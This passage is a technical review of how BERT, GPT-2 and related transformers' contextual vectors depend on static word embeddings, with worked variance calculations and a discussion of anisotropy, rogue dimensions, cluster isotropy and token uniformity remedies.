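where $\bar e$ is the average static embedding of the document. "The dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" would get nearly the same vector, and the encoder would add nothing to a linear map of averaged static embeddings. For tasks that use each token's vector separately, such as finding names or telling word senses apart, the relations differ a great deal, because only the weaker one lets neighboring words affect the vector.

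Real attention does not use fixed matrices like $B_k$. Leaving aside the feed-forward parts, the network is linear in a sentence's embeddings only when the attention weights and normalization factors are held fixed. Every transformer has this linearity by construction, so it is not a sign of degeneration.

### A ceiling on what the word alone can explain

A simple limit applies to the strong claim, whatever the matrix $A$. Let $h_{w,i}$ be the contextual vector of the $i$-th occurrence of word $w$, $\mu_w$ the mean of that word's $n_w$ vectors, and $\mu$ the mean of all $N$ vectors. The total variance splits into two parts:

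$$\frac1N\sum_{w,i}\lVert h_{w,i}-\mu\rVert^2 = \frac1N\sum_w n_w\lVert \mu_w-\mu\rVert^2 + \frac1N\sum_{w,i}\lVert h_{w,i}-\mu_w\rVert^2$$

The first term on the right is the between-word variance and the second is the within-word variance. The cross term is zero because the deviations of each word's vectors from their mean sum to zero. A function of the word alone predicts the same vector for every occurrence of that word, and the prediction with the smallest squared error is $\mu_w$. Predicting $\mu_w$ for every word leaves an error equal to the within-word variance, so no such function can have an R² above the between-word share of the total variance.

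Suppose that contextual vectors are single numbers, and that word A has the values 1 and 3 in two sentences while word B has 5 and 7. The overall mean is 4 and the squared deviations are 9, 1, 1 and 9, so the total variance is 5. The word means are 2 and 6, each 2 away from the overall mean, so the between-word variance is 4. A function of the word alone can therefore explain at most 4/5, or 80%, of the variance.

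A linear map of the static embeddings can fall short of the ceiling, which is the R² from predicting each word's contextual mean. With two words, a straight line passes through both means and reaches the ceiling. But suppose three equally frequent words have static embeddings 1, 2 and 3 and contextual means 2, 6 and 2. The best-fitting line is flat and has an R² of 0, although the word determines the mean exactly. The ceiling measures how much the vectors depend on the word, and comparing it with the R² of a linear fit shows how much of that dependence is linear.

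It is also easy to overestimate how much the embeddings explain. For each output number, a linear fit from 768-dimensional embeddings has 769 adjustable coefficients, counting the offset. If the sample contains fewer distinct words than that, the fit will normally reproduce every word mean exactly, even if we replace the embedding table with random numbers. A fair test needs thousands of distinct words and must score the map on words left out of the fitting. It must also measure variance around the mean. If we add 100 to all four values in the example and average their squares without subtracting the mean, we get 10,821. The within-word part is still 1, so the word seems to explain 99.99% of the total.

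The ceiling also depends on the sample. Ethayarajh found that very common words such as "the", "of" and "to" have some of the most context-dependent vectors. Running text contains many such words, so a sample of it should have a lower ceiling than a sample in which every vocabulary word counts equally.

Self-similarity is closely related to the ceiling. Suppose that all vectors have length 1. Let $s$ be the average cosine between two occurrences of the same word and $r$ the average cosine between two random occurrences, with words weighted by frequency in both. The total variance is then $1-r$ and the between-word variance is $s-r$, so the ceiling is

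$$\frac{s-r}{1-r}$$

The ceiling, $(s - r)/(1 - r)$, is about 43% when $s = 0.6$ and $r = 0.3$. Its numerator is Ethayarajh's adjusted self-similarity, which falls on average towards the upper layers of BERT, so the upper vectors depend more on context. The ceiling may fall less steeply, because $r$ tends to rise over the same layers, which shrinks the denominator.

### The 5% figure

Ethayarajh also reported the best-known result against the strong claim. In every layer of BERT, GPT-2 and ELMo (an earlier model built from recurrent networks), a static vector explains on average less than 5% of the variance in a word's contextual vectors. The analysis used sentences from test collections for sentence similarity and covered words that appear in at least five different contexts.

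This figure is the maximum explainable variance minus Ethayarajh's baseline for random words. Maximum explainable variance is the share of variance across one word's occurrences that the best single direction explains. Unlike a regression on input embeddings, it doesn't use the model's embedding table. If a word's best possible static vector explains under 5% of that variance, its actual static embedding should do no better, so the figure seems to rule out the strong claim by a wide margin.

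That conclusion holds only if the analysis did not first subtract the word's mean vector. Suppose a word's vectors have an average squared length of 100, of which 99 comes from their mean and 1 from scatter spread evenly over 100 directions perpendicular to it. The best single direction accounts for 99% of the total squared length before the mean is subtracted but only 1% of what remains afterward, even though the mean is an excellent substitute for all of the word's vectors. A small percentage after subtraction therefore shows only that the word's occurrences scatter in many directions, and it puts no limit on the between-word share.

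The definition does not mention subtracting the mean, but it refers to a "first principal component", and principal component analysis normally does this first. The GPT-2 results also suggest that the mean was subtracted. Without subtraction, the first component's share for vectors of equal length cannot be lower than their average cosine, because the direction of their mean accounts for that much. Ethayarajh gives an average cosine of about 0.6 between random words in layers 2 to 8 of GPT-2, and found occurrences of the same word to be more alike than random words. The share without subtraction should therefore exceed 60%, but the paper reports around 30%. Unequal lengths could explain part of the gap.

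Another result in the paper suggests that Ethayarajh did not subtract each word's mean before computing the principal components. The paper also uses each word's first principal component as a static vector and tests it on standard word benchmarks. On SimLex-999, a list of word pairs with human similarity ratings, the components from BERT's second layer scored 0.320, compared with 0.194 for GloVe and 0.239 for fastText, another method for static vectors. Components from BERT's last layer scored 0.233. It would be surprising if the main direction of scatter around a word's mean made such a good word vector. Because the paper doesn't state whether the mean was subtracted, the 5% figure is weaker evidence against the strong claim than it first appears.

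### The input term in BERT's sum

A contextual vector is the sum of an input term, an attention term, a feed-forward term and a bias term, and Mickus and colleagues measured each term's share of the whole. A term's share is its dot product with the whole vector, divided by the whole vector's squared length, so the four shares add up to 1. For a whole vector of (4, 3) and an input term of (1, 0), the input share is 4/25, or 0.16. They measured these shares in BERT-base on 10,000 English sentences from the European Parliament, almost 900,000 tokens.

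The input term dominates the lowest layers, but its share falls to 0.045 at the last layer. The attention term's average share is at most 0.3 in every layer, while the feed-forward term's share is at least 0.4 in most layers. The learned biases, which are the same for every token apart from rescaling, make up as much as 23% of the output.

A share of 0.045 does not refute the strong claim, because the other terms can also depend on the token's own embedding. If the layers only amplified their input, and the final vector was 22 times the static embedding, the input term's share would be 1/22, or about 0.045, yet the vector would be an exact linear function of the embedding. The share measures how much of the vector arrives directly through the skip connections, and does not limit how much of it a linear map could predict.

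Experiments on what each term can be used for are more informative. Mickus and colleagues trained a classifier to identify a word's sense in context. In a second experiment, they had a linear classifier recover the original word at positions chosen by BERT's masking procedure. The table gives the average accuracy over five runs.

| Part of the last-layer vector | Word sense (%) | Original word at selected positions (%) |
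|---|---|---|
| Input term | 58.1 | 15.1 |
| Attention term | 66.7 | 49.3 |
| Feed-forward term | 64.6 | 53.8 |
| Bias term | 57.3 | 9.7 |
| All four | 66.0 | 55.7 |

The word-sense result contradicts the strong claim. If a token's vector depended only on its own embedding, every occurrence of "bank" would have the same vector, and the best strategy would be to always choose the most frequent sense, which is right 57% of the time on this data. The input term barely beats that, as expected, but the full vector reaches 66%. Giving each word the most common sense among its five nearest neighbors, without a trained classifier, produced a similar gap (54.4% for the input term and 63.9% for the full vector). Context therefore changes real-token vectors enough to separate senses, though the nine-point gain is modest.

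The result still allows the weaker relation. If "muddy" and "river" shift nearby words in similar directions, occurrences of "bank" near such words will have similar vectors, and a classifier for the senses of "bank" can use that similarity. The attention term, a weighted sum of vectors from the sentence, did better on word senses than the full vector.

The input term helps little at the selected positions, as the scores there show. BERT leaves 10% of the selected tokens unchanged, and a classifier can read those directly from the input. Another 80% are mask symbols, for which it can only guess. The most frequent word piece, "the", is correct for 6% of the targets, so guessing it for every mask adds about 4.8%. The total is about 14.8%, close to the measured 15.1%.

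Mickus and colleagues also tested the one part of the network that is not linear once the weights are fixed. For each layer, they fitted a linear map from the feed-forward network's input to its output. The map left 30% to 60% of the variance unexplained, depending on the layer. They conclude that BERT actively uses its nonlinear functions. This also weighs against the weaker relation, since the feed-forward term is the largest of the four in most layers. The percentages do not apply directly to the final vector, because nonlinear contributions from different layers can reinforce or cancel each other.

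### Recovering the word from its vector

Most of the evidence for a close tie between a contextual vector and its word comes from studies that try to recover the word from the vector. In *On Identifiability in Transformers*, Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) passed 408 examples (21,723 tokens) from a paraphrase collection through BERT-base. At each layer, they trained a linear map from a token's hidden state to its input embedding, which includes the position vector. They counted a token as identified if the map's output was closer to that token's input embedding than to any other input embedding in the same sentence.

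At the last layer, the linear map identified 93% of the tokens. Without a map, hidden states stayed close to their own input embeddings up to layer 4, after which the identification rate fell steadily. Maps trained on one layer also worked on others, but mainly on earlier ones. A map trained on layer 12 worked better on earlier layers than on layer 12 itself, whereas a map trained on layer 1 identified fewer than 70% of tokens on layers 11 and 12. This pattern is consistent with skip connections carrying a copy of the embedding through every layer while other information is added to it.

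A linear map could identify 93% of words even if the static embeddings explained much less than 93% of the variance in the final vectors. Suppose that the final vector consists of an exact copy of the static embedding, with a variance of 1, and a block of context information unrelated to the word, with a variance of 9. A linear map from the vector to the embedding can drop the second block and identify every word. But a linear map from the embedding to the vector, which the strong claim requires, can reproduce only the first block, so its R² is 10%. The identification task is also fairly easy, since the map only has to pick the right token out of 58 on average and can use any position information left in the vector. Brunner and colleagues doubt that position information explains most of the map's success, because another study found that BERT discards much of that information after layer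 3.

In a second experiment in the same paper, Brunner and colleagues measured how strongly a hidden state responds to small changes in each input embedding and expressed each response as a share of the total. If the strong claim held exactly, the share for the token's own embedding would be 100%. The median share was 30.6% after the first layer, 14.4% at layer 6 and 10.7% after the last layer. In the last two layers, some other token had more influence than the token itself in 30% of cases. Most of the influence from context came from close neighbors, although distant tokens mattered more in the deeper layers.

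The word's share of the variance is larger than its 10.7% share of the response. In a linear model with independent inputs of equal spread, a token's contribution to the variance is proportional to the square of its response. Suppose a sentence has 58 tokens and the other 57 split the remaining 89.3% evenly, at about 1.57% each. The token's own square is then about 114 and the other squares add up to about 140, so its embedding accounts for about 45% of the variance. Close neighbors have more influence than distant ones, which makes the split uneven and lowers this number. Correlations between words raise it, because a word partly predicts its neighbors and a regression on the word would also capture some of their influence. By this rough estimate, the word matters much more than the average neighbor, and the context as a whole matters at least as much as the word.

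The loss and recovery of token identity that Voita and colleagues observed also bear on the word's share of a vector. For each layer, they clustered the vectors of 5 million occurrences of the 1,000 most frequent tokens and estimated how much information a vector's cluster gives about its token. The input contained no mask symbols, so these were vectors of real tokens. The recovery took place in the top two layers. A nearest-neighbor check gave almost the same curve across layers. For each of 100 words, they mixed 1,000 occurrences with 9,000 occurrences of the ten words closest to it in the embedding space, such as "are" and "was" for "is", and counted how many neighbors of each vector were occurrences of the same word.

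Voita and colleagues take the recovery as a sign that the vector regains information about its own token from the rest of the sentence. Brunner and colleagues' results allow another explanation, though the comparison is loose because the two groups studied different models. If BERT carries a copy of the embedding through all its layers, a linear map can find it at every layer, but clusters reflect only the largest differences between vectors. The token's identity would then seem to vanish when context dominates the vector and return when the top layers amplify the copy. Under either explanation, the between-word share should rise again near the top, which is hard to reconcile with Ethayarajh's finding that occurrences of the same word become less alike there. Ethayarajh used the released BERT model and sampled many kinds of words, while Voita and colleagues trained smaller models and looked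 only at frequent tokens.

### What the input embeddings predict about other words

A token's vector can hold information about neighboring tokens as well as the token itself. If context shapes the vector, then the vector of "Buddy" in "Buddy chased the cat" should help more in guessing "chased" than the word "Buddy" alone. In *Reconstruction Probing*, Kim, Khilnani and colleagues (2023) tested this on BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT, a smaller model trained to imitate BERT, using 10,000 sentences from a mixed-genre corpus.

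They first ran the full sentence and stored the vector of "Buddy" at every layer. Then they ran the sentence again with every word except "Buddy" masked, and at each layer replaced the vector of "Buddy" with the stored one. They used the probability that the model now gave to "chased" to measure how much information the stored vectors contain about that word. They compared this probability with the one from a run on only mask symbols without positions, using the log odds ratio, which is the logarithm of the ratio between the two odds. For example, raising a word's probability from 0.1 to 0.5 raises its odds from 1/9 to 1, which gives a log odds ratio of ln 9, or about 2.2.

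The stored vectors helped, especially for words that were close by or grammatically linked, but the model could seldom identify the exact word from them. The right answer was among the model's ten best guesses in 22.1% of cases for BERT and about 8% for RoBERTa and DistilBERT. Kim and colleagues then put in the static embedding of "Buddy" with its position and let the model process it normally among the mask symbols. This mostly worked as well as the stored vectors. BERT did slightly better with the stored vectors for some kinds of word pair, but RoBERTa and DistilBERT generally did worse with them. Kim and colleagues therefore attribute most of the gain to static and positional embeddings.

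The static embedding of "Buddy" also passed through all the layers, including the nonlinear ones, before the model made its guess. The result therefore concerns the information available at the input, which the network may have used in a highly nonlinear way, and does not show that contextual vectors contain little beyond the embedding. The test also measured the information a vector carries about other words, while the strong claim is about how the vector itself is composed. Many of the cases in which context did harm were fixed pairs such as "according to" and "United States", where one word already makes the other easy to predict.

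Kim and colleagues warn against concluding that contextual processing hurts the models. Training never exposed the networks to a fully contextual vector surrounded by mask symbols, and the unfamiliar input may have added noise. The researchers suggest masking only the word to be guessed, which would better match the training conditions.

Comparing BERT with static vectors raises a similar problem of interpretation. In *Static Embeddings as Efficient Knowledge Bases?*, Dufter, Kassner and Schütze (2021) gave models incomplete facts such as "Paris is the capital of [MASK]" and had them choose from a list of candidates of the right type. The static method picked the candidate whose fastText vector was closest to that of "Paris", without using any information about the relation. With a vocabulary of a million entries, it was right 41.2% of the time, compared with 39.6% for BERT. With BERT's own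 vocabulary of 30,000 entries, it was right only 26.9% of the time.

If BERT's vectors were nearly static, one could expect to extract equally good static vectors from BERT. Dufter and colleagues tried this by feeding the names to BERT without any sentence and averaging the hidden states at each layer. Nearest-neighbor matching with these vectors did much worse than BERT's own predictions at every layer, and the first two layers did best. Dufter and colleagues recognize that this extraction method is crude and suggest averaging over real sentences instead. Still, the similar headline scores reflect what both kinds of model learn about associations between names, and are not evidence that the vectors themselves are alike.

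### Nearly linear steps between layers

A third kind of evidence concerns single layers. *Your Transformer is Secretly Linear* (Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk et al., 2024) fits the best linear map from the vectors entering a layer to those leaving it, after subtracting each set's mean and scaling both sets to the same overall size. The paper's linearity score, which is the R² of this fit, was about 0.99 in GPT, LLaMA, OPT and other decoders.

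High linearity scores are almost inevitable when most of a layer's output comes through the skip connection. If a layer keeps its input unchanged and adds something completely unpredictable with 1% of the output's variance, the score is still 0.99. Razzhigaev and colleagues found that what decoder blocks add is small compared with the vector they add it to. When the researchers subtracted each layer's input and scored only what the layer had added, linearity fell considerably.

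Even if every layer is nearly linear, the final vector can be far from a linear function of the word embedding. Imagine twelve layers that each add a vector one tenth as long as the original embedding. For a given token, the added vectors all point in the same direction, which depends on the sentence and is unrelated to the word. A linear map from each layer's input to its output explains at least 99% of the variance. After twelve layers, the additions total 1.2 times the length of the embedding, so their variance is 1.44 times that of the embedding. A linear map from the embedding to the final vector therefore explains only 1/2.44, or 41%, of the variance. Razzhigaev and colleagues also note that a chain of seemingly linear blocks can have a nonlinear result. They studied decoders and caution that their findings may not apply to encoders.

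It is doubtful that encoder layers also change the vectors only slightly. In *Jump to Conclusions*, Yom Din, Karidi and colleagues (2023) fitted linear maps between every pair of layers in a 48-layer GPT-2 and a 24-layer BERT, using 9,000 Wikipedia sentences for fitting and 3,000 for testing. Their baseline was the earlier layer's vector, unchanged. In BERT this baseline failed completely between most layers, so they conclude that every block changes the vectors substantially. The fitted maps did better than the baseline between all layers in both models.

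They then fed the mapped vectors to BERT's output stage in place of the real last-layer vectors. From layer 3 onwards, more than a quarter of the top predictions matched those of the full network. In one example, the input was "aldridge had shoulder surgery in" followed by a mask symbol. The top prediction was "time" when they mapped from layer 4 and "2009" when they mapped from layer 12, which is a date, like the full network's prediction of "september".

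For BERT, Yom Din and colleagues replaced the token under study with a mask symbol in every sentence, because the predictions they wanted to interpret occur at mask symbols. The layer 0 vectors therefore differed only by position, so a map from layer 0 cannot test whether a word's final vector can be predicted from its embedding. The GPT-2 maps from layer 0 start from the embeddings of real words, but GPT-2 is a decoder, and its final vectors are used to predict the next word.

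### What the strong claim rests on

None of these studies claims that BERT's contextual vectors are nearly a linear map of static embeddings, and none fits such a map to BERT's real tokens. Meng and colleagues, whose theory of degeneration is specific to masked-word training, claim only that real tokens leave some dimensions unused. Support for near-linearity has to come from three weaker results: linear maps can recover a token's identity from its last-layer vector, static embeddings are about as useful as contextual vectors for guessing neighboring words under artificial conditions, and the relation between adjacent layers in decoders is close to linear. The first and third can hold even when most of a vector's variance comes from context, as the examples of the two-block vector and the twelve small steps show. The second does not concern a vector's composition.

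The evidence against the claim is more direct but consists of only two results. BERT's vectors distinguish senses of the same word, which a function of the word alone cannot do, and a token's own embedding accounts for a median of about a tenth of the total influence on its last-layer vector. Neither result gives the R² of the missing regression on word embeddings. The rough calculation from Brunner and colleagues' shares suggests it would be well below 1 and well above 0.

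Those shares, like the other encoder results in these studies, were measured on models from 2018 and 2019 or on small models trained for the research. BERT adds position vectors to its input and normalizes after every residual addition, and both affect how much of the original embedding reaches the last layer. Encoders that represent position by rotating queries and keys, such as those of Park and colleagues, start with the static embedding alone, so their balance between word and context may differ.

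## Cones, dominant dimensions and similar tokens

Researchers have measured the shape of contextual vectors much more often than their dependence on word embeddings. They have tested whether the vectors lie in a narrow cone, whether they form clusters, and whether tokens in the same sentence become more similar. In several models, the results depend heavily on a few of the 768 coordinates.

### The average cosine, layer by layer

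Ethayarajh sampled 1,000 random word occurrences at each layer of BERT, GPT-2 and ELMo and averaged the cosine similarities between words from different contexts. The average differed from 0 in every layer except ELMo's input layer, which builds a word's vector from its characters and ignores the context. Upper layers were generally more anisotropic than lower ones. In GPT-2 the average rose steeply from layer 8 and came close to 1 in layer 12, so the vectors of two random words usually pointed in almost the same direction there. BERT's average was much higher in layer 11 than in layer 12.

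The cosine of two independent random vectors in 768 dimensions has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of about 0.036, so even an average cosine of 0.2 is far from what evenly spread vectors would give.

In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) repeated the measurement on 500,000 pairs of tokens from Wikipedia. They added RoBERTa and XLNet, which learns to predict words in shuffled orders. The table gives the average cosine and, in parentheses, the share of it that comes from the strongest coordinate. Layer 0 is the static embedding layer.

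| Layer | BERT | RoBERTa | GPT-2 | XLNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.07 (16%) | 0.14 (73%) | 0.48 (5%) | 0.04 (30%) |
| 3 | 0.23 (79%) | 0.66 (84%) | 0.59 (29%) | 0.05 (16%) |
| 6 | 0.38 (79%) | 0.68 (75%) | 0.49 (35%) | 0.51 (91%) |
| 9 | 0.38 (74%) | 0.68 (65%) | 0.47 (36%) | 0.83 (98%) |
| 11 | 0.51 (88%) | 0.70 (67%) | 0.64 (28%) | 0.98 (99.6%) |
| 12 | 0.37 (69%) | 0.75 (66%) | 0.89 (76%) | 0.88 (97%) |

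The common claim that anisotropy grows with the number of layers is only roughly true. *Shrink the longest* (2025), which proposes a method for reducing anisotropy, repeats it, but GPT-2's average falls through the middle layers and BERT's falls at the end. BERT and RoBERTa also differ by a factor of two in the last layer, although both were trained to predict masked words.

The text also affects the average. *Meaning at the Planck scale?* (2024) measured several BERT models on astrophysics and particle-physics writing and found an average slightly above 0.2 for BERT and just below 0.1 for Astro-HEP-BERT, a model specialized in those fields.

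### A few coordinates that dominate the cosine

The percentages in the table come from splitting the cosine into one contribution per coordinate:

$$\cos(u,v)=\sum_{i=1}^{768}\frac{u_i v_i}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

In layer 11 of BERT, one coordinate contributes 88% of the expected cosine similarity between randomly chosen tokens. If all coordinates contributed equally, each would account for about 0.13%. Timkey and van Schijndel call such dominant coordinates "rogue dimensions".

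A single large coordinate is enough to produce a cone. Suppose one coordinate of every vector equals 20 and the other 767 vary independently around 0 with a standard deviation of 1. The squared length of each vector is then about 400 + 767 = 1,167, and the dot product of two unrelated vectors averages 400. The average cosine is therefore about 0.34, close to BERT's value, even though the other 767 coordinates are isotropic. XLNet is a more extreme case. In its last layer, one coordinate averages 180, while the others average about 0 with a standard deviation of 0.77.

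A constant coordinate raises every cosine by about the same amount, so it leaves the ranking of pairs almost unchanged. A coordinate that varies strongly does more harm. If it equals 20 for half of the tokens and 0 for the rest, two unrelated tokens that both have the large value get a cosine of about 0.34, while all other unrelated pairs get about 0. The remaining 767 coordinates change these values by only about 0.03, so the cosine depends mostly on whether both tokens have the large value.

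Timkey and van Schijndel deleted the strongest coordinate and checked how well the new cosines predicted the old ones. In BERT, the new cosines explained 5% of the variance in the old ones in layer 11 and 21% in layer 12. BERT's dominant coordinate therefore varies a great deal between tokens, and it largely determines which tokens look similar in the top layers. In the last layer of GPT-2, the new cosines explained 23% of the variance after three coordinates were deleted.

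The dominant coordinates respond strongly to periods and to the first position in the input. In layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2 and RoBERTa, pairs of first-position tokens have an average cosine similarity above 0.99, compared with 0.62 in GPT-2 and 0.56 in RoBERTa for pairs of tokens elsewhere.

Timkey and van Schijndel also set each coordinate to zero in turn and measured how much the model's word probabilities changed. In the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, the coordinates that dominate the cosine hardly affected the predictions. The mismatch between influence on the cosine and on the predictions was milder in BERT. The evidence on whether disabling coordinates harms a model is mixed, however. Kovaleva and colleagues (2021) studied coordinates with unusually large values and found that disabling them can notably impair both pre-trained and fine-tuned models.

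Standardization removes the imbalance by subtracting each coordinate's mean and dividing by its standard deviation, so every coordinate has the same spread. Timkey and van Schijndel tested it on 4,577 word pairs that people had rated for similarity, averaging each word's vectors over 200 to 500 sentences. Standardized vectors matched the ratings better than the originals in every model and layer except BERT's early layers. They also matched about as well in the last layers as in the middle ones, so the apparent loss of word meaning in the last layers was mostly due to how similarity was measured. Subtracting the mean alone helped most models but failed in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the dominant coordinates have very high variance.

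These coordinates also affect measurements of how much a vector depends on its word. Ethayarajh found that vectors for different occurrences of the same word become less similar in higher layers. Timkey and van Schijndel repeated that analysis without the five strongest coordinates and found that these vectors were consistently similar in all layers of all four models, while the average cosine between random tokens never exceeded 0.25. Information about the word therefore persists to the last layer.

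The missing regression of contextual vectors on static embeddings would also depend on whether the coordinates are standardized. Suppose a static embedding explains 60% of the variance in each of 767 coordinates with variance 1, and none of the variance in one coordinate that tracks position and has variance 3,000. The overall R² is 460/3,767, or 12%, but it rises to 60% after standardization.

Effective rank has a similar weakness. Suppose the squared singular values of a set of vectors are 90, 5, 3 and 2. The first alone reaches 90% of the total, so the effective rank is 1. Removing it raises the effective rank to 3, because 5 and 3 make up only 80% of the remaining total. The data in the other three directions have not changed. A low effective rank can therefore result from one direction having a very large singular value, without the vectors having lost information.

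If RoBERTa's last-layer vectors all had the same length, their average cosine of 0.745 would put at least 74.5% of their total squared length along one direction. Even if the rest were spread evenly over the other 767 directions, the effective rank would be about 470, compared with 690 for an even spread over all 768. Meng and colleagues used uncentered vectors when they found a lower effective rank in RoBERTa without mask symbols, so part of that gap could come from a difference in how strong the shared offset was.

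### Clusters and local isotropy

Vectors that form a cone overall may have a different structure locally. Cai and colleagues argued in 2021, in *Isotropy in the Contextual Embedding Space*, that the space contains isolated clusters and low-dimensional surfaces, and that the vectors are isotropic within them. On this view, a model can have high cosine similarities overall and still use its space well locally.

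Rajaee and Pilehvar (2021), in *A Cluster-based Approach for Improving Isotropy in Contextual Embedding Space*, tested this with a measure that does not rely on cosines. For a unit vector $u$ they compute

$$F(u)=\sum_i \exp(u\cdot w_i)$$

over all word vectors $w_i$. They do this for each principal direction of the data and divide the smallest result by the largest. A score of 1 means that the vectors extend equally in all directions. For the points (11, 0), (9, 0), (10, 1) and (10, −1), $F$ is about 112,000 along the horizontal axis and 5.1 along the vertical one, so the score is about 0.00005. After centering, both values are 5.1 and the score is 1.

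On a collection of sentence pairs, BERT's last-layer vectors had an isotropy score of 0.00005, and RoBERTa's had a score of 0.000003. Rajaee and Pilehvar then divided the vectors into clusters and centered each cluster separately.

| Treatment of the vectors | BERT | RoBERTa | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00005 | 0.000003 | about 10⁻¹⁷⁴ |
| One common center | 0.010 | 0.015 | about 10⁻²²⁰ |
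| 20 clusters, each centered | 0.262 | 0.603 | about 10⁻⁴⁷ |

The results for the two masked-word encoders support Cai and colleagues' view, but those for GPT-2 do not. Rajaee and Pilehvar suggest that earlier work misjudged GPT-2 because it relied on cosine similarity. After local centering, GPT-2's vectors lie around a single line and extend in both directions from the origin. Random pairs then point the same way about as often as opposite ways, so their average cosine is near 0 even though the vectors occupy almost none of the space. The exponential measure is also flawed because it depends on vector length. Doubling the four uncentered points in the example lowers the score from 0.00005 to 0.000000002 without changing any angle. GPT-2's tiny scores may therefore partly reflect the large values of its dominant coordinates.

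*Isotropy, Clusters, and Classifiers* (2024) argues that isotropy is incompatible with clusters, so complete isotropy may not be a sensible goal for vectors that group words by meaning.

In BERT, some clusters consist mostly of punctuation or of common words such as "the" and "of", and the directions in which these clusters spread most reflect sentence structure more than meaning. Rajaee and Pilehvar found a related pattern in verbs with several senses, using sense-labeled sentences to measure the distance between occurrences of the same verb. In BERT, the average distance was 14.2 between occurrences with the same tense but different meanings, and 14.9 between those with the same meaning but different tenses. The gap is small, but RoBERTa and GPT-2 showed a gap in the same direction. A change of tense often changes the word form and therefore the static embedding, so the result is consistent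 with the token's own embedding contributing substantially to its representation.

### Why the tokens of a sentence become alike

The usual explanation for token uniformity is repeated averaging in attention. Suppose two tokens have vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), and attention weights each token's own vector by 0.6 and the other's by 0.4. Attention alone turns them into (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6), which raises their cosine similarity from 0 to 0.92. A second round raises it to 0.997.

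A skip connection slows this down. Adding the input back gives (1.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 1.6), with a cosine of 0.47, and the next two layers raise it to 0.77 and then 0.91. At every layer the part the tokens share doubles, while the difference between them grows by a factor of only 1.2. Over the three layers, the singular values of the pair go from 1 and 1 to 8 and 1.7. Neither falls to zero, so the pair keeps full rank even as the vectors point in increasingly similar directions.

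In *Addressing Token Uniformity in Transformers via Singular Value Transformation*, Yan, Gui and colleagues computed the singular values of each sentence's token vectors in BERT, using sentences from the GLUE language tasks. None of the singular values was zero, but they became more unequal with depth, and the median normalized value fell from 0.12 to 0.04. The average cosine similarity between tokens rose over the same layers.

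This rise is weaker evidence than it looks, because Yan and colleagues did not subtract the cosine between tokens from different sentences, which BERT's cone also raises. With that baseline subtracted, Ethayarajh found that words in the same BERT sentence generally become less alike in upper layers, though they remain more alike than random words. In GPT-2, they were no more alike than random words. But when Timkey and van Schijndel removed the five most dominant coordinates, similarity within a sentence increased steadily with depth. BERT therefore seems to have some token uniformity, but far less than the raw cosines suggest.

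Yan and colleagues' remedy, SoftDecay, makes the singular values of each sentence more equal. It leaves the directions unchanged and replaces every singular value $x$ with

$$f(x)=-\frac{\ln(1-\alpha(x+\alpha))}{\alpha}$$

where $\alpha$ is negative. It then rescales the results so that the largest value stays the same. With $\alpha=-1$ the function is the natural logarithm, and singular values of 100 and 10 become 100 and 50.

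They applied it to the last layer of four encoders without fine-tuning and tested the vectors on seven collections of sentence pairs with human similarity ratings. The score is the rank correlation between the model's similarities and the ratings, times 100. The table also gives results for WhiteBERT, which uses whitening to equalize the variance in all directions and so make the vectors isotropic.

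| Encoder | Original vectors | WhiteBERT | SoftDecay |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 63.0 | 67.8 | 71.3 |
| RoBERTa | 59.5 | 67.2 | 68.5 |
| DistilBERT (6 layers) | 64.1 | 67.5 | 69.8 |
| ALBERT | 51.9 | 62.2 | 64.1 |

DistilBERT gained least, as expected if uniformity increases with depth. ALBERT, which uses the same weights in every layer, gained most. Yan and colleagues tried five values of $\alpha$ and kept the best, which may somewhat overstate the method's benefit.

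The gains were smaller when the encoders were fine-tuned with SoftDecay in place. BERT improved from 65.0 to 68.2 on a small inference task, but by less than one point on sentiment and on judging grammar. ALBERT and DistilBERT scored slightly lower with it on paraphrase detection.

A weaker cone could account for part of SoftDecay's gain on sentence similarity, so the results do not prove that token uniformity caused the poor scores. The longest direction in a sentence's token vectors combines what those tokens share with the offset shared by all tokens in the model, and SoftDecay reduces the relative weight of both.

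### Whether transformers must be anisotropic

Masked-word training cannot be the only cause of the cone, because GPT-2, which is trained to predict the next word, has a stronger cone than BERT. A common explanation is that the cone comes from the loss function and the many rare words in a vocabulary. Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024), in *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers*, looked for the cone in models where this effect should be absent.

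Several models that read characters or bytes instead of word pieces were all clearly anisotropic in at least one layer, as measured by average cosine. Those that also predict characters or bytes, and so have no rare words to push away, seemed even more anisotropic than the others. In three families of speech models, every layer had an average cosine of at least 0.2. Most of the image transformers were anisotropic too, but MiT was isotropic and ViT had low averages throughout. Most of the image networks that use convolutions instead of attention were isotropic.

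Godey and colleagues also tested whether a shared offset explains the cone by checking whether the average cosine rises with the length of the mean vector from layer to layer. The two were correlated in most word-piece models but not in GPT-2, some speech models and two character models. However, the correlation can fail even when an offset produces the whole cone. For vectors of equal length, the average cosine is the squared length of the mean vector divided by the squared length of the vectors, so a layer with longer vectors can have a longer mean and a lower cosine.

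One experiment tested for a cause inside the network by adding the same random vector to all inputs of a single untrained transformer block with BERT's initial settings. The outputs were slightly more anisotropic than the inputs, whatever the size of the added vector. As the vector grew, each token concentrated its attention weight on fewer others.

Godey and colleagues followed the queries and keys of a retrained BERT through its saved checkpoints. During training, the average query and the average key in most attention heads drifted into the same or opposite directions, and attention became sharper. They propose that training favors sharp attention and that the drift helps produce it.

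The drift can sharpen attention only in a limited way. Write each query as the average query plus a deviation, $q_t=\bar q+q'_t$, and each key as $k_s=\bar k+k'_s$. The attention score is then

$$q_t\cdot k_s=\bar q\cdot\bar k+q'_t\cdot\bar k+\bar q\cdot k'_s+q'_t\cdot k'_s$$

The terms $\bar q\cdot\bar k$ and $q'_t\cdot\bar k$ are the same for every token $s$ that $t$ can attend to, so they cancel in the softmax. A large average query therefore matters only through $\bar q\cdot k'_s$, which favors the same tokens for every query. The drift could help a head attend to periods or to the first token from every position in a sentence, but it cannot help "bank" attend to "muddy" in particular. Godey and colleagues say that they show correlates of anisotropy, not causes, and that they have not proved that sharp attention requires anisotropy.

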